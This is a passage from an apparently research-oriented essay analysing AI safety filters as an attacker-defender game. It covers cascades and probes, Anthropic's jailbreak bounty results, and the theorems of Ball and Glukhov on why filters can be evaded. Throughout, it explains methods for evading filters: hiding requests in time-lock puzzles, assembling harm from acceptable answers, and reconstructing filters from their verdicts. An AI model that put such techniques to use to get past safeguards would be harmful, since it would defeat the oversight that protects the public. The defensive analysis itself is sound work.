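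The loop has a guarantee that ordinary adversarial training lacks. When it stops, the training data already contain the attacker's best reply to the final filter. Everything else in the data can only add to the loss, so the filter's loss under attack is no greater than its loss in training. The guarantee holds only if the defender's program finds the attacker's best reply. For many attacker models, nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and a real attacker may find a better disguise than the program. Li and Vorobeychik partly address this by restarting the search from many random points. They also found that the filter held up fairly well when attackers behaved somewhat differently from the model, though only in tests on spam and handwritten digits.

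### Features that the attack needs

A defender who tries to add every possible substitute will never finish. It would be better to find a feature that has no substitute because the attack fails without it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if the attacker can't change it by itself without breaking the attack. They looked for such features in PDF files that carry malicious code.

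As these files show, distance can be a very poor measure of transformation cost. An attacker can insert large amounts of code that does nothing, which moves the file far from the original by any distance formula but leaves the attack intact. Removing a single tag is a tiny change, yet it may disable the attack completely. A defence that assumes small changes are easy for the attacker and large ones are hard will therefore misjudge which changes to expect.

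Tong and colleagues trained four detectors against attacks that changed feature values directly, then tested them against a program that alters real files and checks that the malicious code still runs. The training worked for the two detectors that used a file's content and general data, but gave inadequate protection to the two that used its internal structure. When the team repeated the training with the conserved features held fixed, the structural detectors became robust as well. Standard statistical methods for selecting features had failed to identify the conserved ones, so the team wrote a separate algorithm to find them.

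Detectors trained on the real attack program resisted that program but were fragile against others. Detectors trained with conserved features withstood every attack the team tried, including some that changed features the team had classed as conserved. The result is encouraging, but those changes show that a feature without a known substitute may turn out to have one.

### What harmful text has to keep

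Conserved features are hard to identify in text. A malicious file has to run, and a tester can check this by opening it on an isolated computer. A fraudulent email has to give its victim a way to respond, such as a link or an account number, so that is a reasonable candidate. A dangerous answer from an AI system has hardly any surface features that qualify, because the attacker can accept a different language, order or vocabulary as long as he can recover the information.

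The attacker therefore has to keep the information, and a filter can measure it only by understanding the text. Anthropic's testers do something similar when they grade jailbreaks. For each test question, a language model lists details that a useful answer would contain, and a grader counts how many appear in the answer, whatever its wording. But the testers know the question in advance, while a filter has to recognise dangerous answers to questions nobody has listed. A feature is also useful only if it is rare in harmless content. Much of what a weapon maker needs to know also appears in textbooks and vaccine research, so blocking all of it would produce many false positives.

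Classifying the whole conversation may be more promising than classifying the answer alone. An attacker who wants a disguised answer has to tell the model how to disguise it, and an exchange classifier receives those instructions too. It can still fail, because it is usually smaller than the model it guards and may not understand instructions that the larger model can follow.

The model's activations are another candidate. To give a useful answer, the model has to infer what the attacker wants, however the attacker words the request. In its summary of the 2026 system, Anthropic argues that this makes probes hard to fool, since manipulating internal representations is much harder than manipulating output. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the signal is conserved in Tong and colleagues' sense. The model might represent some disguised requests in a way that the probe's fixed weights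 miss.

### The price of measuring with a cascade

Filters that measure meaning are expensive to run, and a cascade limits the expense. Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 100. If the first stage passes on 5% of traffic, the average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units

compared with 100 for running the second stage on everything. Suppose also that the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 98%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. Independence matters little here. Depending on how far the errors overlap, the result can only lie between 93% and 95%. The cascade thus saves 94% of the cost for a loss of 3 to 5 percentage points in detection.

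An attacker can change this calculation by targeting the first stage. If he finds a disguise that cuts the first stage's detection rate to 60%, the cascade catches at most 60% of his requests, however good the second stage is. The defender can respond by making the first stage more sensitive. But if it then has to pass 30% of traffic to the second stage to catch the disguised requests as reliably as before, the average cost rises from 6 units to 31, so the attacker has made the defence about five times as expensive even though his disguise no longer works.

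A cascade should therefore use the first stage that is cheapest to run while still being hard to fool. The cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so their false positive rates also multiply, which helps the defender. If the first stage passes 5% of harmless exchanges to the second, and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade refuses one harmless exchange in 2,000.

### From written rules to training data

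Anthropic's filters are the most thoroughly documented attempt to make evasion difficult while keeping the measurement burden tolerable. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the work begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, while forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Including allowed categories gives the classifier harmless examples close to the boundary, which reduces unnecessary refusals.

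A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The team also translates and paraphrases the examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks. It then adds ordinary harmless requests and fine-tunes language models on the result. When a new threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new data instead of waiting to collect real examples. This method also addresses substitutes, because each rule produces many wordings of the same content.

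After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. The stop is final, so one mistakenly high estimate is enough to block a harmless answer.

Training for this is awkward, because the label describes the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences and then diverge, one into harmful content. Ordinary training would push the estimate for the shared beginning towards 50%. In the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues avoid this when training the probe. They average its score over 16 tokens, which removes isolated spikes, and weight the error at each token t by

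wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Suppose the scores at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −4 and 2. The third point gets 99.5% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless answer, a high score also gets most of the weight, and the probe learns to avoid it. Each technique helped by itself, and using both worked best.

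### A 40-fold saving

The 2026 paper describes three successive replacements for the original pair of filters, starting with the exchange classifier. The first cascade put a smaller classifier, which cost a third as much, in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so much of the saving came from engineering unrelated to cascades.

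The small first-stage classifier then accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, because it had to read all traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33, and running the second on a tenth of the traffic adds 0.1, for a total of 0.43. Using a probe as the first stage reduces the 0.33 almost to zero. With 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was. Together, the two reductions give the 40-fold saving in the paper's summary, which compares the final system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold.

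Cunningham and colleagues chose the probe for its accuracy as well. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with weapons. A probe that used every layer of the model failed to stop about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier it would replace and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, which uses more compute, but it also flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked much better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data.

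The test used a fixed collection of attacks. The team also chose the best weights for each combination on the same data it used to report the results, so the combinations probably look slightly better than they are. The design also limits how much the second stage can help. An exchange that the probe rates as harmless never reaches it, and for one that does, the probe still supplies 55% of the final score. A disguise that lowers the probe's score therefore helps the attacker at both stages.

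The figures for the four systems are as follows, with costs relative to the original pair:

| System | Computing cost | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
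| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The progress on refusals looks smaller than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from an earlier version of the pair, tested on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in that sample and was not statistically significant. The version of the pair in the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier did. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the filter flagged correctly, so the false positive rate may be lower.

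### What the testers had to achieve

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, trying to find one strategy that made the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as many of the listed details as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

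That is a good result, but a rate estimated from a single case is very uncertain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The data don't justify ranking the final system above the first cascade, because at the cascade's rate testers would find one or none about half the time. These calculations treat each attempt as independent, though one tester makes many related attempts. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds.

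The time needed to find an attack measures S more directly, and it has not risen steadily. The four universal jailbreaks against the original pair took 27 hours on average by the testers' own estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the first cascade took 33 hours on average. None of these was universal, but experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade with considerable effort and automated tools. S may therefore be much lower for a skilled attacker with good software than the programme's results suggest.

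The success criterion also leaves out some attackers. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person would need reliable, detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. But an expert who is missing one step needs only one answer. A strategy that worked on five of the eight questions would be useful to some people but wouldn't count as high-risk.

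Earlier tests of the first-generation system used a similar criterion. For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, 183 of them took part. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours, with a range from 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody obtained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, though some testers did extract harmful information. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An attacker who finds an error like that can get past the filter without disguising anything. The prototype was hard to evade partly because it was so strict, and it refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

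In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including $20,000 for the universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, and an automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions.

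### Outside tests and other probes

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built and sells the system. Outsiders carried out most of the attacks, but Anthropic chose the questions, ran the programmes and decided what counted as success. In the 2026 paper, it thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the system. The paper gives no separate results from any of them, so readers can't compare their findings with Anthropic's. A test by an organisation that set its own success criterion and published both its failures and its successes would be much stronger evidence.

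Other developers have reached similar designs, which gives some support to the general approach. According to Cunningham and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with cascades in 2025 and gave most weight to the tokens that suggest harm. Their probe classifies a whole text once, while Anthropic's updates its classification as the answer is written and can stop it partway. Cunningham and others had earlier built classifiers from the model's last layers. In the 2026 tests, simple probes did worse when they used fewer layers, which suggests that useful signals are spread through the whole model.

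OpenAI's cascade begins with a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology at all and sends only that content to a more expensive stage, while Anthropic's probe looks for harm from the start. To get past OpenAI's first stage, an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation, which is probably harder than making a conversation about biology look innocent. But that stage also sends every harmless question from biology students and researchers to the more expensive one, so Anthropic's design should cost less where many users are scientists. Nobody has published a test of the two designs against the same attackers.

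### What the price would stop

A rough estimate in dollars suggests that these filters could deter attackers who make little from each success. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found one attack, which fell short of universal. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $174,000. A similar disguise would also make the model less capable, as the exam scores under the older disguises showed. A fraudster who hopes to make $200 from each success would need about 870 successes to pay for the search alone, and the developer would probably notice him before then.

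The price is lower for an attacker who gets lucky early, has better tools than the testers, or needs fewer than six answers. It also falls when a group of attackers shares a disguise or buys one from someone, which divides S by the total number of times they use it. A state weapons programme could easily pay the full $174,000, and no plausible increase in search costs would deter it. The defender would instead have to raise W until the disguised answers were no longer worth having.

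## The case that filtering alone cannot hold

An attacker with enough money can evade a filter if any disguise gets past it. Cryptographers have proved that, for some AI models, such a disguise always exists if the filter has much less computing power than the model. Other researchers argue that even a filter that judged every answer correctly would fail, because an attacker can combine answers that are each acceptable. Both groups still see a use for filters but conclude that filters are not enough on their own.

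### A gap in computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that must run much faster than the model it guards. The filter's developer may train it on any data and try any prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters. It must also accept ordinary prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything.

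Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. In the standard version, from 1996, the sender multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, and picks a random number r. To open the puzzle, the solver squares r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Because the sender knows p and q, they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver needs ten squarings to reach the solution, 16. The sender divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. The solver's work grows in proportion to t, while the sender's hardly grows even when t is huge. The solver has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved that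 solvers have no shortcut, but decades of experience suggest that they don't.

If the model can run long enough to solve such a puzzle and the filter can't, only the model can read a harmful request hidden inside it. A filter might still block anything that looks like a puzzle, but Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt.

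The theorem starts from any model M that runs for time t per token and any generator G of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. If the puzzles are secure, there exist another model M′ and an attacker's generator G′ with these properties:

- Given a prompt from G′, M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful request hidden in it.
- Given an innocent prompt from G, M′ nearly always behaves just like M.
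- No filter that runs for much less than t^ε steps can tell the two kinds of prompt apart with more than a small advantage over guessing.

Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps, but not one that takes ten billion, which is 1% of the model's time. The closer ε is to 1, the smaller the gap in running time the attacker needs.

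A larger filter narrows the gap if it does more steps in sequence. A filter that reasons at length before its verdict, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, gains more against these puzzles than one that does more calculations in parallel, though users wait longer. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. They doubt that this helps much, because developers could use such a filter in place of the model if they could trust it, and it would need a filter of its own if they couldn't.

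*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, goes further and concludes that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem supports a narrower claim, about the computation that an external filter uses on each exchange. A probe isn't external in this sense, because it reads the model's activations after the model has done the heavy computation, so it wouldn't have to solve the puzzle itself. Whether it would recognise the request inside needs to be tested experimentally. An output filter could also help, because in this construction M′ gives the same kind of answer that M would give to an undisguised request.

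### Harm that an output filter cannot see

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which read both the request and the answer. The theorem assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, because that measure represents what happens when somebody acts on the answer. For any model M, they construct a model M′ and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model, can distinguish the harmful answers of M′ from the harmless answers of M. One example they give of harm that is hard to see in advance is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

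This theorem covers stronger filters than the first, but it has less bearing on instructions for weapons. The construction locks the harmful content in a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to open than the model takes to write the answer. An attacker who wanted to read the content would have to open the puzzle. If he chose one he could open, a filter with as much computing time could open it too. The 2026 paper includes this condition in its conclusion that output filters fail when they have less computing power than whoever uses the output.

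The defender's position is worse if the model helps the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that attackers can use, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no filter with a practical running time can recognise the harmful prompts, even if the filter is much more powerful than the model. Allowing the filter to rewrite prompts, instead of only blocking them, doesn't always solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark, a hidden signal in AI-written text, can survive certain kinds of editing, then a hidden request can survive them too.

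### From constructed models to deployed ones

For every model M, there exists a constructed model M′ that no weak filter can guard, but M′ contains a routine that looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and obeys the request inside. A developer has no reason to build such a routine. Marinov and Fitzgerald write in their notes that the theorem does not show that attackers can jailbreak an arbitrary deployed model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates these results when it presents them as applying to every system of filters, now and in the future.

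The notes describe M′ as collaborating with the attacker, while the 2026 paper states that there is no collusion. The two descriptions are compatible because someone must have built the routine into M′, but any user can then trigger it without sharing a secret with the model.

The existence of one bad model matters most to people who can't inspect the models they are responsible for. A regulator who wanted to certify a single low-compute filter for every company's model would need it to work for M′ too, which the theorem shows is impossible. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors get access to models' parameters. A developer who trained the model and can study its internals has less reason to worry about M′.

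Ball and colleagues also argue that contrived weaknesses tend to appear in practice. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed theoretical until 2016, when thieves used it to take more than $60 million. Language models can follow complicated instructions without a specially added routine, so a real model might do some of what M′ does.

To test this, the researchers sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts in five ways that take some computation to undo, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. These percentages count prompts that reached the model, whether or not it gave a useful answer. The paper gives only two examples for a current commercial model.

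According to Quanta Magazine, another team, led by Jaiden Fairoze, used the same idea to get past the filters of Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues instead say the attack defeated the safeguards trained into those models. If they are right, the attack shows a weakness in model training as much as in filters.

### Limits on judging meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) approaches the problem through the theory of computation. It defines a filter by a set P of permissible texts. The filter returns a text unchanged if it belongs to P, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible one, such as a refusal. P could depend on the words in a text, but developers usually want it to depend on what the text means.

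By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly classify every program as malicious or harmless. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the difficulty of detecting viruses as evidence that the problem arises in practice. One reply is that imperfect filters can still help, since people find antivirus software useful even though it misses some viruses.

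Their own theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden after a transformation that the recipient can undo. For any permitted text a and any forbidden text b, some reversible transformation turns b into a, and the recipient may know how to reverse it. A filter that receives only a can't detect this, so by the second assumption it must forbid a too. The same argument works for every permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

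The proof requires the recipient to have information that the filter lacks. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't cover filters that examine the request and the answer together, as an exchange classifier does. Such a filter would normally also receive the attacker's instructions for the transformation.

The theorem also assumes that a filter must be certain a text is harmless, whereas a defender in Dalvi and colleagues' game can act on probabilities. A soup recipe could in principle be a coded weapon plan, but if only one recipe in a billion is, the filter should let recipes through, because blocking them all would do far more harm than good. An attacker can worsen the defender's odds by choosing the most innocent-looking disguise, but this takes effort and causes the model to make mistakes. A worst-case theorem shows that a disguise exists, but not how much effort it takes or how many mistakes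 it causes, so it can't settle whether a filter is worth having.

### Harm assembled from acceptable answers

Some attackers don't need a disguise, because they never ask for anything forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful whole w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each part e is acceptable by itself and S is the structure that joins the parts together. If the attacker requests each part in a separate conversation, a filter that sees one conversation at a time has no way to recognise w. Better classification of individual answers doesn't help, because every verdict is already correct.

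The attacker must know S or learn it along the way. A model will give anyone the letters of the alphabet, but they help only someone who already knows what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the practical risk varies from case to case. They also prove that, under strong assumptions about the model, an attacker can in principle recover any forbidden text as long as the filter permits two different outputs. With only two outputs, each answer conveys one bit, so at eight bits per character, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 answers, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

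In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from a series of answers. Let p₀ be the probability he gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question before he uses the model, and p₁ the probability he gives to it afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the factor p₁ in front gives the first 100 times as much weight, because only the first attacker ends up knowing the answer.

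A filter can guarantee safety in this sense by limiting the expected leakage of each answer to some amount ε (unrelated to the ε in Ball and colleagues' theorem). Over k queries the total is then at most

k · ε + a term for what the answers reveal in combination

The second term is zero if the answers are independent, given what the attacker already believes. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple filter that stays within the limit by returning the model's answer with probability ε/m and a blank otherwise, where m is the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose m is 1 and the developer wants the total over 100 queries to stay below 1. Then ε is 0.01, and the filter returns a blank 99 times out of 100. Harmless users get these blanks too, so the model loses 99% of its usefulness on every query the developer applies the filter to.

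More sophisticated filters can do better, but the paper proves a limit for them too. How much an honest user can learn depends on how far their question is from the dangerous ones, so a vaccine researcher may lose a lot even if someone who wants help with a poem need not lose anything. The guarantee also has to hold for the worst possible series of questions, and a developer who settles for stopping most attackers can block far less.

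The 2024 paper includes an experiment with multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. One small attacking model gained about twice as much biology information from acceptable questions as from a conventional jailbreak (0.95 versus 0.43 on the leakage measure). Llama Guard 3, checking both requests and answers, flagged about 0.34 exchanges per attack that used acceptable questions, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. In one of the four comparisons, the difference could also have been due to chance. Exchange classifiers have since improved on filters like Llama Guard 3, but they still don't have access to what the same person asked elsewhere.

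### Why a benchmark score is not an equilibrium value

Research in 2025 found many published defences much weaker against adaptive attackers than their authors had reported. The game explains why this is to be expected. Let L(C, A) be the share of harmful requests that get past filter C when the attacker uses strategy A. A benchmark with a fixed collection of attacks, A₀, measures L(C, A₀). An attacker who knows the filter chooses his strategy afterwards, so the defender should care about

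max L(C, A), over all the strategies A that the attacker can afford

If the attacker has the resources for A₀, this maximum is at least as high as the benchmark figure and may be much higher. A score on fixed attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on how often the filter fails.

Testing with fixed attacks can also mislead a developer choosing between filters. In Ball and colleagues' experiment, the share of original prompts that got through was 45 percentage points lower for Llama Guard 2 than for ShieldGemma. When the attacker could pick the most successful of the five disguises for each filter, the difference shrank to 4 points. A determined attacker would try more than five disguises, so the measured success rates are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve.

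Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on what the attacker gains and gives up, as well as on the share of attacks that pass. A useful evaluation therefore also records how many hours and queries a successful attack took and how much the disguise worsened the answer. Paid testers who adapt to the filter, as in Anthropic's programmes, provide better evidence of this than any benchmark. Even these tests can only show that an attack exists, and a more skilled team may find one that takes less effort.

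Some filters withstand many attacks, especially on narrow tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to make models reveal secrets such as passwords. A filter that checked each answer for the known secret values let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter had a short list of exact strings, and nothing the attacker told the model could change that list. Glukhov and colleagues' argument still applies in principle, since a transformed secret would no longer match. No such list exists for dangerous biology, but a developer can use such a filter for passwords and leave harder judgements to other safeguards.

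### Changing other parts of the game

People who doubt that filters can hold recommend safeguards that change other parameters of the game:

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | The share of attackers among users, and the cost of getting in | Honest users without credentials lose access |
| Training the model to refuse | The chance that a request which passes the filter gets a useful answer | The same disguise may work on both |
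| Removing dangerous knowledge | The value of an answer to the attacker | Legitimate researchers lose it too |
| Monitoring across accounts | How often an attacker can reuse a disguise, and his loss if caught | Privacy, and some answers get out first |

The condition from the previous section, S/n + W < G, shows how the four safeguards work. Suppose the search cost S is $10,000, the number of uses n is 100, the cost per use W is $50 and the gain per use G is $200. The total cost per use is $150, so the attacker goes ahead. Any one of the safeguards could stop him. If getting access costs another $10,000, or monitoring ends the attack after 50 uses, the total cost per use rises to $250. If the model refuses half the requests that pass the filter, or its answers are worth half as much because it has less of the relevant knowledge, the expected gain per use falls to $100.

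None of these changes would deter an attacker who values a single answer at a billion dollars. A safeguard against him has to bring his chance of success close to zero. Completely removing the knowledge from the model would do that, but Quanta Magazine calls this challenging at best, because developers train their models on nearly the whole internet. Denying him access to the model would also work, if the developer could identify him.

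Glukhov and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as one of computer security, where engineers routinely defend systems they can't make perfectly safe. They recommend monitoring users and separating trusted from untrusted sources, so that untrusted text can't reach tools or data through which it could do damage. In the game, these measures lower the defender's loss from a false negative but don't change the filter's error rate.

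Ball and colleagues want developers to build judgement into the model, because the model always has enough computing power to evaluate what it is doing. But an impossibility result also applies to trained refusals. Glukhov and colleagues cite a proof that if a model has any chance of misbehaving, some prompt will make it misbehave. Like the theorems about filters, this proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find.

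Training the model to refuse also does little against an attacker who combines acceptable answers into something harmful, because no single question warrants a refusal. Monitoring across accounts addresses this problem more directly, since the defender can look for patterns that don't appear in any single exchange. The attacker's best response is to spread the questions over more accounts or over several companies' models, because no company can see the questions sent to its competitors.

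## How much each side can learn about the other

Every strategy described so far depends on one side knowing something about the other. An attacker who calculates the cheapest disguise needs to know the filter, and a defender who wants to make evasion unprofitable needs to know what the attacker gains and what a disguise costs. The attacker can learn about the filter by sending content and seeing whether it passes. The defender has fewer ways to learn about the attacker, because the attacks it most needs to study are the ones its filter missed.

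### Finding a disguise from verdicts alone

Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do with verdicts alone. Their attacker knows which features exist, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to see the verdict. The cost of a disguise is the sum of its feature changes, each weighted by how much that feature matters to him, as in the formula that Li and Vorobeychik later revised to allow for substitutes. He wants a message that passes and costs at most k times as much as the cheapest one that passes. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable if he can always find such a message with a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size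 of the problem. They prove two results for linear filters:

- If the features are continuous, he can get within any chosen factor of the lowest cost, such as 1.01.
- If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, he can get within a factor of 2.

When features are continuous, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. The attacker therefore needs only the relative weights of the features, and can work these out from the filter's verdicts by finding how far each feature must change before the verdict flips. Yes-or-no features can change only once, so a disguise may need many of them. But as Lowd and Meek explain, if a disguise has more than twice as many changes as necessary, two of them must lower the score so little that one better change could replace both. A disguise that can't be shortened by such a replacement or by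 dropping a change therefore has at most twice as many changes as the shortest one.

Working out which features matter at all can be much harder. In the earlier example with three features, suppose the attacker knows his own costs but not the filter's weights, and tries disguises in order of cost. The first five fail and the sixth, which removes A and B, passes. He still doesn't know C's weight, because a filter that ignored C would have given the same verdicts. C adds 1.0 to the score but never changes a verdict at threshold 0. Checking this means looking at every combination of the other features, which is easy with two but not with 200. The attacker can evade the filter without solving this problem, which Lowd and Meek prove is NP-complete in general, as hard as finding out whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total.

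They also tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. These are the results for attackers who could change either 23,000 dictionary words or only the 1,000 most common ones:

| Filter | Words available | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
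| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

In every setting, at least half of the disguises were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The shorter word list cut the queries by a factor of ten or more and added only a few changes, so an attacker with a rough idea of the important features saves a lot of effort. These figures exclude runs in which the search failed at the first step, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expect attackers could manage with far fewer queries.

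### Why evading is easier than copying

An attacker could also try to reconstruct the whole filter and then use his copy to calculate a disguise. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) show in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that this can be far more work than necessary. They study filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear filters and detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of normal content.

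After some queries, many filters still fit the verdicts. An attacker who wants an accurate copy of the filter has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere. For convex regions in general, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who only wants to evade the filter can stop as soon as one item is a good disguise against all the remaining candidates, even if they disagree about other items.

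The number of queries an attacker needs to get close to the lowest cost depends on the shape of the filter and on how the cost is measured. If the blocked region is convex and the cost is a sum over features, as Lowd and Meek assume, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, D. If the allowed region is convex instead, the method in the paper needs on the order of D⁵ queries. With 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵, so even a polynomial number can be impractical. If the blocked region is convex but the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message, the attacker can need exponentially many queries.

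### From spam filters to neural filters

All of these results assume that the filter stays fixed and that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of their values without limit. These assumptions fit neural text filters poorly. No text lies halfway between two others, so convexity has little meaning for someone who can only send text. A probe is linear in the model's activations, but users of a commercial system can't see the activations or set them directly. The guarantee that an attacker will find a nearly optimal disguise therefore doesn't apply to these filters.

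This is only limited help to the defender. The lack of a proof that evasion is easy doesn't make it hard, and the attacker doesn't need a nearly optimal disguise if a more expensive one still costs less than he gains. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that resists this kind of learning by blocking everything except two messages. An attacker who knows only the more expensive message can find the other only by luck or by trying almost every possible message. But such a filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

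Recent experiments suggest that attackers can learn a lot about neural filters from their verdicts too. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, report that they could closely copy the decisions of language-model filters by observing those decisions. The UK AI Security Institute reports an automated black-box attack that got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from any human-written attacks. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the same attack also produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters.

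An attacker can evade a filter without copying it, but a copy lets him test disguises without sending them to the developer. A disguise that passes the copy may still fail against the real filter, but after testing on the copy he needs far fewer real attempts, so the developer has less to notice.

### How much each reply reveals

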